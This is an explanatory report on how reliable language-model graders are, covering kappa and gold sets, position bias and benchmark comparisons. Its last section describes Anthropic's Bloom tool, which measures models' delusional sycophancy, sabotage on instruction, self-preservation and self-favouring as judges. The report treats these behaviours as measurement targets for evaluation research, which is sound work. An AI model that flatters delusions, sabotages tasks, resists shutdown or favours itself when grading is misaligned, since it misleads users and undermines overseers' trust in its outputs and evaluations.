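# How reliable are model graders? Gold sets, juries and the separation of authors from graders

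## Model graders, gold sets and juries

A model grader is a large language model (LLM) that scores or labels the output of another model. Much of the literature calls it a "judge" or an "autorater", and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". Developers use graders to compare models and to decide whether a new version of a product improves on the old one. Researchers also use them to label data and to supply the feedback from which other models learn. People used to do most of this work. A grader is faster and usually cheaper, but it makes mistakes, which can go unnoticed in its scores. Evaluators therefore check graders against answers that people have already labelled, and some poll several graders instead of one. How much a check against labelled answers shows depends on which answers it includes and who labelled them.

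### From an answer to a score

A short program can grade some answers. For a multiple-choice question, it compares the model's letter with the answer key, and for a coding task, it runs tests. String matching, which compares an answer with a stored text, goes wrong when correct answers can differ in form. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives an example from the benchmark CORE-Bench, where the program marked 96.12 wrong because the stored answer was 96.124991…. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on that benchmark. It scored 95% after staff fixed this and several other faults and ran the model in a less restrictive setup.

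A program can round a numerical answer before comparing it with a reference, but it can't standardize prose this way. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback on students' faulty programs. One comment might point out that a loop stops too early and another might propose replacing the loop, and both can be right without sharing a phrase. To judge a comment, a reader has to work out what the student intended, what the code does instead, and whether the proposed repair would work (the diagnosis can be right and the repair wrong). Older metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference text, so they give low scores to good answers that are worded differently and can give high scores to a false answer that differs from the reference only by a "not".

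Using models to grade answers became standard practice after Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human expert about which of two answers was better 85% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 81% of the time.

One MT-Bench item shows the steps. The model under test must write a travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A program pastes the question and the answer into a fixed text called the grader prompt. Under this prompt, the grader must act as an impartial judge and consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. That list is the rubric, and it gives the grader little guidance. The grader must also write a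 short explanation and then a rating from 1 to 10 inside double square brackets, so that the program can find the number. If the grader finds two sentences that start with "The" and gives the rewrite a 5, that rating is the verdict. The program does the same for both turns of all 80 questions, and the average of the 160 ratings is the reported score. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 8.99 and the much weaker LLaMA-13B scored 2.61.

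Many later evaluations use a separate rubric for each item and grade each criterion as pass or fail. For a customer-service model that handles a refund, Anthropic suggests rubric criteria such as whether the model explained the resolution clearly, and ordinary code to check that the refund went through. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines rubric criteria and code checks in one score. Each criterion has a weight, the weights add up to 100, and an answer passes if the criteria it meets have a total weight at or above a threshold. With weights of 40, 35 and 25 and a threshold of 70, an answer that meets the first two criteria scores 75 and passes.

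### Gold sets, juries and calibration

A gold set is a collection of items with labels that evaluators treat as correct and use to check a grader. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method as collecting several human ratings for each item and merging them into a single gold label. This work is slow. Jain and colleagues built a gold set from the feedback that six models gave on 366 faulty programs. Human experts judged 453 of the 5,973 comments invalid, and labelling the output of five of the six models took about 200 person-hours. Any gold set contains clear cases, on which competent people readily agree, and borderline cases, where the merged label hides their disagreement.

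A jury is a group of graders that score the same item, and each member is a juror. The name goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), which proposed a panel of diverse models in place of a single one. The vote matrix is the table of every juror's vote on every item before anyone combines the votes. Here is an invented one for five jurors and three answers:

| | Juror 1 | Juror 2 | Juror 3 | Juror 4 | Juror 5 | Majority |
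|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Answer B | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Answer C | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |

Answers A and B look identical in the last column, although one more changed vote would have failed B. Close votes can be common. When Looram and colleagues had two five-member juries judge the same criteria, the jury of large models split three to two on about 9% of decisions, and the jury of small models on roughly 30%. Five votes also provide less evidence than they seem to if the jurors make mistakes on the same items.

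"Calibration" has two meanings in this field, and a grader can be well calibrated in one sense but poorly calibrated in the other. When Anthropic advises developers to calibrate graders against human experts, it means comparing the grader's verdicts with human ones and adjusting the grader until the two rarely differ. The word has that meaning here, and it also covers correcting a score for the grader's known errors. Elsewhere in machine learning, a model is calibrated if its stated confidence is accurate, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence.

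### The two-by-two table

When verdicts and gold labels are both of the pass-or-fail kind, four numbers hold the whole comparison:

| | Gold label: good | Gold label: bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader passes | a | b | a + b |
| Grader fails | c | d | c + d |
| Total | a + c | b + d | N |

Accuracy, or raw agreement, is (a + d) / N, the share of items on which the grader and the gold label agree. Sensitivity is a / (a + c), the share of good items that the grader passes. Specificity is d / (b + d), the share of bad items that it fails. Some studies treat a fault as the "positive" result, which swaps the names "sensitivity" and "specificity".

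Cohen's kappa asks how much of the agreement exceeds what chance would produce. If the grader handed out its passes and fails at random, in the same proportions as before, it would still agree with the gold labels on some items. That chance agreement is

p_c = [(a + b)(a + c) + (c + d)(b + d)] / N²

and, with p_o for the accuracy,

kappa = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything worse.

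If a grader passes all 100 answers in a set and 95 of them are good, then a = 95, b = 5, and c and d are both 0. Accuracy is 95% and sensitivity is 100%, but specificity is 0 because the grader caught none of the five bad answers. Chance agreement is (100 × 95 + 0 × 5) / 10,000, which is also 95%, so kappa is 0.

Real graders come close to this. Jain and colleagues used 14 models, released between 2023 and 2025, to grade the programming feedback. Most passed more than 96% of the valid comments but typically caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but passed only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of the 14. Only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so graders could miss most of them and still have high accuracy.

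Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 25% checks 1,000 comments, 75 of them invalid. It passes 888 of the 925 valid comments and catches about 19 of the invalid ones, for an accuracy of 90.7%. A grader that passed every comment would have a higher accuracy, 92.5%, but a kappa of 0, compared with 0.24 for the first grader. If half of the comments were invalid, the first grader's accuracy would drop to about 60%. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance for developers contains the same warning about lenient graders and recommends chance-corrected measures for this reason.

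Kappa, too, depends on the mix of items. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, show this with two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and decided which dogs were fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 of the 60 (88%), with 52 "yes" verdicts and one "no", yet kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers changed the agreements to 27 "yes" and 26 "no" and left the seven disagreements alone, kappa rose to 0.77. A low kappa on a lopsided gold set can therefore mean that the grader is poor, or just that the set has too few bad items to tell. Sensitivity and specificity are easier to interpret than kappa when they are reported separately, with the number of items behind each.

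### Repeatability, agreement and truth

When people call a grader reliable, they often don't distinguish between whether it gives the same work the same grade each time, whether its grades match human grades, and whether the human grades are right.

The easiest test of a grader's consistency is to run it again on the same items. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran each of three open models three times. On MT-Bench conversations, where the grader picks the better of two models or declares a tie, the most consistent grader gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases. Developers can remove most of this variation by making the model always choose its most likely next word. On a test of factual consistency in summaries, that setting lowered accuracy (averaged over good and bad items) by less than one percentage point compared with a single ordinary run, though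 a majority vote over three runs was one to three points more accurate than the fixed setting. Consistency doesn't show that a grader is accurate, since a grader that passes every item is perfectly consistent.

A grader's agreement with people has to be compared with a human baseline, and the choice of baseline matters a good deal. The MT-Bench figures of 85% for GPT-4's pairwise verdicts and 81% for the human experts leave out ties. With ties counted, they fall to 66% and 63%. Many studies also measure a grader's agreement with the median of several human ratings, then compare it with the agreement between individual humans. This favours the grader, because a median smooths out the quirks of individual raters. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, corrected for this by holding out one human at a time and scoring that person against the median of the others.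 They used three sets of software judgements: summaries of code, the notes that programmers attach to a change, and the readability of code. On all three, the best grader from the original study scored below the held-out human overall. Newer graders (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) were not consistently better.

In the same data, six human raters scored each programmer's note from 0 to 4 on how well it described the change, and all six gave the same score to only 8.5% of the notes. On nearly half, the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart. Taking the median still gives each note a single score, but He and colleagues call it a "ground-truth illusion" to treat that score as the uniquely correct answer. Another round of rating sometimes increases agreement. Haldar and Hockenmaier note that for SummEval, a widely used set of rated summaries, agreement among the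 expert raters rose from a kappa of 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 in the second. But when a criterion has several defensible readings, further rounds may only teach the raters to adopt the same one.

The human raters who produced the labels may also have been given a different task from the grader. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) traced how later studies used the "fluency" criterion from SummEval. The human raters had a definition and compared five summaries at a time on a scale from 1 to 5. Later studies of model graders variously dropped or rewrote the definition, showed the grader one or two summaries at a time, and used scales ranging from 1–3 to 1–100. A strong correlation between the human and model scores is then hard to interpret, because it is unclear what quality they have in common.

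### Who writes each part

Different people or models can produce the items, the rubric, the gold labels and the verdicts. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues designed the questions by hand and supplied the grader prompt, 58 people (mostly graduate students) cast the human votes, and GPT-4 gave the verdicts. These roles overlapped, because GPT-4 was also one of the six models under test and its reasoning was shown to people whose choices differed from its own. In 34% of those cases, the person was willing to switch. In the system of Looram and colleagues, human experts write the rubric and models cast the votes. A team short of expert time could have a model draft the rubric, or label the gold set too. If that model or a close relative also does the grading, which this report calls closed-loop authorship, the two-by-two table largely compares the model with itself, and sensitivity and specificity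 can both be high on answers that an expert would reject.

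## Twenty-one graders tested on three labelled benchmarks

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders from nine providers on three benchmarks that already had gold labels. The runs, in March and April 2026, produced about 541,000 judgements. The graders ranged from small, cheap models such as Qwen 3 8B to the frontier models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. All used the same prompt template, so the results show fairly directly whether a grader that does well on one gold set also does well on another.

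### What the gold labels record

All three benchmarks consist of pairs of answers, and the grader has to pick the better one. In MT-Bench, the gold label is a person's vote for one of the two answers or for a tie, whether or not the winning answer was correct. Norman and colleagues used 2,391 of these comparisons.

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses objective correctness as its gold label. The researchers started with hard questions that had known solutions, covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and an automatic check marked each answer right or wrong. The researchers kept only the questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, which gave them 350 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Because the same model wrote both answers, recognising a model's style doesn't help a grader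 much. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the pairs may be unusually hard for GPT-4o itself to grade.

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 pairs of answers, and people verified which answer in each pair is better. In 1,431 pairs, one answer is a correct piece of mathematics or code and the other is faulty. Another 740 concern safety, where the better answer is often a refusal, and the remaining 814 are chat. Some of the chat pairs are very clear cases, such as an MT-Bench answer rated 10 against one rated 1.

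The standard RewardBench loader for model graders puts the winning answer first in every pair, so a grader that always picked the first answer would score 100%. Any other grader would have a kappa of 0, because chance agreement equals actual agreement when the gold label never varies. Norman and colleagues avoided both problems by shuffling the positions.

### Three protocols

In the agreement protocol, each grader judged every pair once, and the researchers compared its verdicts with the gold labels. The consistency protocol covered 17 graders on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. Each grader judged every pair three to five times, with the answers in both orders. These judgments give the test-retest reliability, which is 1 if a grader always repeats its verdicts, and the flip rate, which is the share of pairs where the verdict changes when the answers are swapped.

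The bias audit used only MT-Bench. It measured position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears, as the distance between 50% and the share of wins that went to position A. It measured verbosity bias, a tendency to favour the longer answer, as the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict.

Every grader ran at temperature 0, which means it always chose its most likely next word. The researchers also switched off or restricted built-in reasoning in most of the models that have it, so the results may not hold for those models when reasoning is on.

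### Raw agreement and kappa

The table gives results for six of the graders and the average of all 21. "Match" is the share of verdicts that agree with the gold label.

| Grader | MT-Bench match | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench match | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench match | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 | 95.6% | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 94.3% | 0.879 |
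| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 66.4% | 0.283 | 89.2% | 0.769 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% | 0.309 | 88.3% | 0.745 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 86.8% | 0.715 | 92.0% | 0.834 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 64.5% | 0.289 | 82.9% | 0.616 |
| Average of 21 | 83.1% | 0.444 | 79.1% | 0.554 | 91.2% | 0.810 |

On MT-Bench, every grader's match rate was 34 to 41 points above its kappa. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement among three balanced labels (first answer, second answer, tie). They warn that a grader with "85% agreement" on MT-Bench has a kappa of only about 0.48.

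That explanation doesn't fit the arithmetic. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the size of the gap:

p_o − kappa = (1 − p_o) × p_c / (1 − p_c)

Here p_o is the raw agreement and p_c the chance agreement. On a balanced two-way choice, p_c is one half, and kappa is lower than raw agreement by exactly the error rate, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. With three equally common labels, p_c is one third and kappa rises to about 0.78. For 85% agreement to give a kappa of 0.48, chance agreement would have to be 71%, which would require more than four-fifths of the labels to be the same.

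The rest of the gap comes from ties. Norman and colleagues' match rate leaves out every pair that the human called a tie, but their kappa appears to include those pairs, since they describe it as a comparison over three labels.

The paper doesn't give the raw agreement with ties included, but an invented example comes close to its averages. In 1,000 comparisons, people prefer the first answer in 400, prefer the second in 400 and call 200 a tie. A grader that never declares a tie agrees with people on 83% of the 800 decided pairs, which is its match rate. Its kappa on those pairs is 0.66. With the ties included, it agrees with people on 664 of 1,000 pairs, or 66.4%. Chance agreement is 40%, so kappa falls to 0.44. The treatment of ties explains 17 to 22 of the 39 points between 83% and 0.44, or about half, depending on whether one restores the ties before or after correcting for chance. Counting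 ties lowered GPT-4's agreement with people by a similar amount in the original MT-Bench study.

JudgeBench and RewardBench have no human ties, and there the gap is close to the error rate, as the formula predicts. On RewardBench the average gap is 10.2 points and the average error rate is 8.8%, and on JudgeBench they are 23.7 points and 20.9%. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro has a higher match rate on JudgeBench than Claude Opus 4.6 but a lower kappa, by margins that are impossible if both measures use the same 350 items. Ties declared by the graders may explain this mismatch.

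Lopsided verdicts can produce a large gap between raw agreement and kappa even without ties. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compared graders with one another on how well AI agents use software tools. When the graders had reference answers, they agreed on 79.1% of verdicts on average, with a kappa of 0.419. Without the references, agreement rose to 92.6% but kappa rose only to 0.559. The prompt had pushed the graders towards a narrower range of verdicts, and much of the extra agreement was therefore not real consensus.

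Any grader that makes mistakes will therefore have a gap between raw agreement and kappa. Norman and colleagues are still right that 85% on MT-Bench is less impressive than it looks, partly because leaving out ties removes many borderline cases. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, were most common when the models were nearly equal. For a fairly close pair of models, the number of votes needed to detect a difference rose from 186 to 300 when ties counted as half a vote for each side. Differences in how often the graders themselves declare ties also change both raw agreement and kappa, so *LLMAdBench* (2026), which tests graders on advertising in model answers, reports each grader's tie rate.

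Figures for agreement on MT-Bench can also come from different subsets. The full set has 3,355 human-labelled comparisons, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026). *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) scored graders only on the 1,132 items where all the human votes agreed. A grader should agree with humans more often on those items than on the full set.

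### How a grader can be consistent and wrong

Qwen 3 8B had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest of the 17 graders. Yet swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash was similar, with a reliability of 0.988 and flip rates of 12.2% and 21.9%. These two graders had the largest position bias, 0.192 and 0.125.

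An invented grader shows how this happens. It judges 100 pairs, each with one better answer. On 80 pairs it picks the better answer in either order. On the other 20 it always picks whichever answer comes first. If someone runs it five times with the answers in the same order, it gives the same 100 verdicts each time, so its test-retest reliability is perfect. If the better answer comes first in half of those 20 pairs, the grader gets the other 10 wrong on every run, and a majority vote over the five runs corrects none of them. Swapping the answers changes its verdict on all 20 pairs, so it gets those 10 right and the other 10 wrong. Its accuracy is 90% in both orders, so comparing the two accuracy scores would not reveal the problem, but comparing the verdicts pair by pair would.

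As a simple remedy, Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2023 running the grader with the answers in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins twice. Any other result is a tie. They had tested early graders on pairs of very similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Claude-v1 did so 23.8% of the time and chose the first answer in 75% of cases. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5%.

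Recent frontier graders change their verdicts much less often, although ordinary MT-Bench pairs are also easier to tell apart than those test pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro changed theirs on less than 4% of MT-Bench pairs and about 2% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with averages of 9.9% and 17.3% for all 17 graders.

Norman and colleagues recommend that when a grader's test-retest reliability is above 0.95, developers confirm that its position bias is below 0.10 before calling it reliable. GPT-4o-mini would pass this check on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.959 and a bias of 0.047. On JudgeBench, however, it changed its verdict on 38% of pairs when the answers were swapped, slightly more often than Qwen 3 8B. It is safer to check how often verdicts change after a swap on the task at hand, because preferences for the first answer on some pairs and the second on others can cancel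 out in an overall bias figure, and a figure from easy pairs may not hold for hard ones.

Verbosity bias was tiny by comparison, with a correlation between length and verdict below 0.011 for all 21 graders. But a correlation across ordinary answers is a weak test, because length and quality vary together and one can mask the other. Zheng and colleagues had instead padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list that each already contained. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 8.7%. *Judging the Judges* similarly uses 50 pairs in which one answer is about 2.8 times as long but no better, so an unbiased grader should declare a tie. It adds 25 pairs in which the shorter answer has been cut off, to check that graders still prefer a longer answer when it is more complete. Norman and colleagues caution that their result comes from a single prompt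 and doesn't show that verbosity bias has gone away.

### The grading method

Norman and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed the model, but changing the grading method can matter just as much. Wang and colleagues had the same models score answers separately or compare them side by side, with or without written reasoning. They then used either the model's most likely verdict or an average of the possible verdicts weighted by their probabilities. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 87.3% depending on the combination. That range is about as wide as the one across Norman and colleagues' 21 graders, whose match rates ran from 78.8% to 85.1%. For the small model Mistral-7B, accuracy ranged from 51.5% to 80.4%.

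*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) tested the model Qwen 2.5-72B on short student answers and found that it agreed strongly with experts on two-way grades, but less strongly as the rubric became finer.

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways to build a grader that gives a single answer a numerical score:

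- **Single rubric:** the model receives the whole rubric and gives a score in one call.
- **Metaprompting:** a model first rewrites the rubric, adding an expert persona, decision rules and examples.
- **List of items:** the model checks each required element in a separate call, and a program adds up the points.
- **Criteria decomposition:** a model splits the rubric into smaller criteria, and a program tunes their weights on synthetic answers.
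- **DSPy optimisation:** a software tool called DSPy searches for a prompt that lowers the error on synthetic answers.

They tried these methods with five models on four sets of human-scored work. PERSUADE contains 235 school essays, and BioTAQ has 48 answers to specialised biology questions. TwistDNA consists of 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA through a company's software, and HarmBench of 596 responses to harmful requests. The measure was the average distance from the human score, adjusted for the length of each scale, so lower is better. These are the results for GPT-4.1, where a dash means that there was no such test:

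| Method | PERSUADE | BioTAQ | TwistDNA | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.120 | 0.038 | 0.098 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.129 | 0.133 | 0.436 |
| List of items | – | 0.144 | 0.086 | – |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | – | – | 0.235 |
| DSPy optimisation | 0.202 | 0.122 | 0.188 | 0.469 |

GPT-4.1's error on HarmBench ranged from 0.098 to 0.469, depending on the method. When all five models used the single rubric, their errors ranged only from 0.098 to 0.146.

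Dev and colleagues' headline figure is that the single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points. The baseline graders also used a single rubric, but on weaker models, so the figure measures the benefit of a better model. The table has the evidence about method, which is less clear-cut than the title suggests. With metaprompting on HarmBench, four of the five models had almost exactly the same error (0.436 or 0.437), and with DSPy on TwistDNA four had an error of 0.188. Different models rarely agree so closely, so the rewritten prompts may have caused them to give nearly the same scores. In that case the results reflect a few bad prompts more than the methods in general.

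The best method also depended on the model. On BioTAQ, the list of items cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 0.263 to 0.155. GPT-4.1 did slightly better with the single rubric, but with only 48 questions that difference could be chance.

Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1 with non-experts, three for the essays and three for the biology answers. The model's error was about 3 points lower than theirs on the essays, and the difference on the biology answers was not statistically significant. With so few people, this is only a rough guide to how well non-experts grade. Grading 47 essays cost about $0.19 with the model and $300 with a person.

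### From one task to another

Llama 3.3 70B ranks 5th of 21 graders by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues' abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but their table of ranks puts this one at 15. Minimax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th between the same two benchmarks. Eleven of the graders move at least four places between one benchmark and another, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro is in the top three on all three benchmarks.

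Some of these changes in rank reflect only small differences in kappa. All 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie between 0.376 and 0.511, and only 0.03 separates 5th place from 15th. With 2,391 comparisons, sampling error could move each kappa by roughly that much in either direction, so Llama's 5th place means little. Its result on JudgeBench is stronger evidence, because kappas there range from 0.271 to 0.875 and Llama's is 0.283. It picked the correct answer only 66.4% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%.

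JudgeBench also shows progress that barely appears on MT-Bench. Between GPT-4o in 2024 and GPT-5.4 in 2026, kappa rose from 0.309 to 0.606 on JudgeBench but only from 0.451 to 0.457 on MT-Bench. GPT-4o wrote the JudgeBench answers, which put it at a disadvantage and may explain part of the rise there, but GPT-4.1 scored between the two, at 0.487. A developer who checked these graders only against human preferences could choose a cheap older model to check mathematics, believing it was as good as a new one.

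Rankings carry over between some tasks. The published ranks on JudgeBench and RewardBench have a correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation between MT-Bench and either of the other two is only about 0.5. The closer match between JudgeBench and RewardBench makes sense, since nearly half of RewardBench consists of correct and faulty mathematics or code, much like JudgeBench. The weakest graders tend to be weak on all three benchmarks. Qwen 3 8B, GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x22B are in the bottom five on each.

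Even when graders rank in the same order on two benchmarks, their scores differ. Llama 3.3 70B matched 89.2% of the gold labels on RewardBench but only 66.4% on JudgeBench. Scores can vary just as much within one benchmark. Lambert and colleagues found that an earlier model, Llama 3 70B, chose the right answer in 97.6% of RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs but only 58.9% of its hard ones, many of which came from a set built to fool graders.

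A good score on one gold set is thus reasonable evidence that a grader will do well on similar items with the same prompt, but weak evidence about anything else. Norman and colleagues advise testing on at least two benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness. This takes little effort and can rule out poor graders, but it can't show how often a grader will be wrong on a new task. To measure that, a developer has to run the grader on labelled examples from the new task, including hard ones, with the same prompt and scale it will use in practice.

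## Forty hand-labelled transcripts behind an automated safety test

Bloom is an open-source tool from Anthropic that measures how often a model shows a particular kind of bad behaviour, such as encouraging a user's delusions or resisting shutdown. To check the tool's grader, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, hand-labelled transcripts from the task itself instead of relying on a general benchmark, but they labelled only 40.

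### From a description to a rate

A researcher gives Bloom a written description of a behaviour, with example transcripts if any exist. Models then do the work in four stages:

1. Understanding: a model reads the description and writes out what the behaviour is, how it comes about and why it matters.
2. Ideation: a model invents scenarios that might draw the behaviour out, each with a situation, a simulated user and instructions for the model under test.
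3. Rollout: a model holds the conversation with the model under test, playing the user and any software tools.
4. Judgment: a grader reads each transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. Another model then writes a report on the whole set.

One behaviour is "delusional sycophancy", which means going along with a user's fantastical beliefs. The simulated user might believe they can talk to their pet by telepathy, and the model under test has five turns to play along or bring them back to reality. A transcript that scores 7 or more counts as showing the behaviour. Bloom's main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that reach that score.

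Gupta and colleagues published how often 16 models showed four behaviours: delusional sycophancy, sabotage on instruction, self-preservation, and favouring themselves when acting as a judge. They ran three sets of 100 conversations for each model and behaviour, or 19,200 in all. Claude Opus 4.1 graded every conversation and also ran the test's other three stages.

### The check against human scores

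While developing Bloom, the team read transcripts, looked for the grader's mistakes and revised the grader's prompt. Once the prompt was final, they scored 40 transcripts by hand and ran 11 graders on them. This order matters because a prompt revised on those 40 transcripts would have fitted them better than it fitted new ones. The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours and came from across the range of scores.

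The Spearman correlations below, from Anthropic's announcement of Bloom, measure how similarly two sets of scores rank the same items. The intervals are rough calculations from the sample size.

| Grader | Correlation with human scores | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.86 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 to 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
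| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.19 to 0.68 |
| o4-mini | 0.27 | −0.05 to 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.23 | −0.09 to 0.51 |

Gupta and colleagues note that Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 probably did best partly because the team had refined the prompts on those two models' failures. GPT-5's 0.47 was therefore measured with a prompt tuned for other models. GPT-5's scores also varied a good deal when it graded the same transcripts five times, while the Claude models' scores hardly ever changed. An average of several GPT-5 scores might therefore have come closer to the human ones. The tuning isn't a problem for someone who runs Bloom with Opus 4.1, but anyone who switches to another grader should repeat the comparison with human scores.

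The team also sorted the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10). Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed most consistently on the low and high transcripts. For a few transcripts, one score was low and the other high. The team found no common cause. Some of these transcripts were full of technical jargon, and others showed behaviour that people could reasonably interpret either way.

Another check needed no human scores. The team made ten altered models by giving Claude Sonnet 4 or Sonnet 3.7 hidden instructions to show a quirk, such as defending the moral worth of inanimate objects. Bloom then held 50 conversations with each altered model and 50 with its ordinary version, and the team repeated this three times. The grader could not see the hidden instructions. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. For example, the elicitation rate for defending objects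 was near 0% for the ordinary model and about 70% for the altered one. The exception was self-promotion. The team read those transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

This check covers all four stages, but a comparison of two rates can succeed even when many individual scores are wrong. Suppose an altered model shows its quirk in every conversation and the ordinary model never does. A grader that misses 30% of real cases and wrongly flags 20% of the others would report rates of 70% and 20%, a gap easily detected with 50 conversations per model. The team also gave the altered models the same description of the quirk that Bloom received, which probably made the behaviour easier to recognise.

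### What 40 labels can support

The intervals in the table come from a standard approximation. It converts a correlation r to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n items. With 40 transcripts the standard error is 0.164. For Opus 4.1, z is 1.293, and the 95% interval runs from 0.971 to 1.616, which converts back to correlations of 0.75 and 0.92. The approximation is slightly too narrow for rank correlations and treats the transcripts as a random sample.

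Opus 4.1 is therefore a fairly good grader of transcripts like these. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a squared correlation with human raters of at least 0.4, or a correlation of about 0.63, before combining a grader's scores with human labels. The whole interval for Opus 4.1 is above 0.63, but the whole interval for Sonnet 4.5 is not.

The overlap between these two graders' intervals doesn't mean that the difference between them is due to chance. Both scored the same transcripts, and their scores correlate at 0.85. If the two were equally good, a gap this large would have a probability of roughly 3%, according to a test that accounts for the correlation. This is only moderate evidence of a difference, because the team compared 11 graders.

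The sample is much too small to check each behaviour separately. With 40 transcripts across 12 behaviours, each behaviour gets three or four on average, so a grader could do well overall while regularly misreading one behaviour.

For pass-or-fail verdicts, such as whether a transcript reaches 7, the limits are easy to work out. A grader with an error rate of e gets n items in a row right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect result leaves plausible:

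| Labelled items, all graded correctly | Error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 40 | 7% |
| 299 | 1% |

Sensitivity and specificity each depend on only part of the gold set. If people had scored 20 of the 40 transcripts at 7 or above and the grader had caught all 20, it could still be missing 14% of such cases in general.

Small sets are also a poor way to choose between graders. If two graders are right on 90% and 85% of items and make their mistakes independently, the worse one will score higher on a set of 40 labelled items about 20% of the time and tie about 11% of the time. With 400 items, it will score higher only about 1% of the time. Fewer labels are enough if the two graders tend to fail on the same items.

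Human votes on pairs of AI systems show the same problem. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) examined 23 pairs for which the full set of votes showed a clear enough preference. For 15 pairs, samples of 25 votes favoured the same system as the full set at least 95% of the time. Seven pairs needed 50 votes and one needed 100. Claude Opus, as a judge, failed to reproduce the human preference on eight of the pairs at any sample size tested, because its verdicts mostly favoured the other system or were too evenly split.

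Many evaluations have little human checking. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 healthcare studies that used model graders. In 13 of them, no human expert checked the results, and the median number of experts was three. Experts are sometimes hard to find. In *Vintage Code, Modern Judges*, Fandina, Amram and colleagues (2025) describe this problem for old programming languages such as COBOL, and warn that companies may use unchecked graders to decide which models to deploy.

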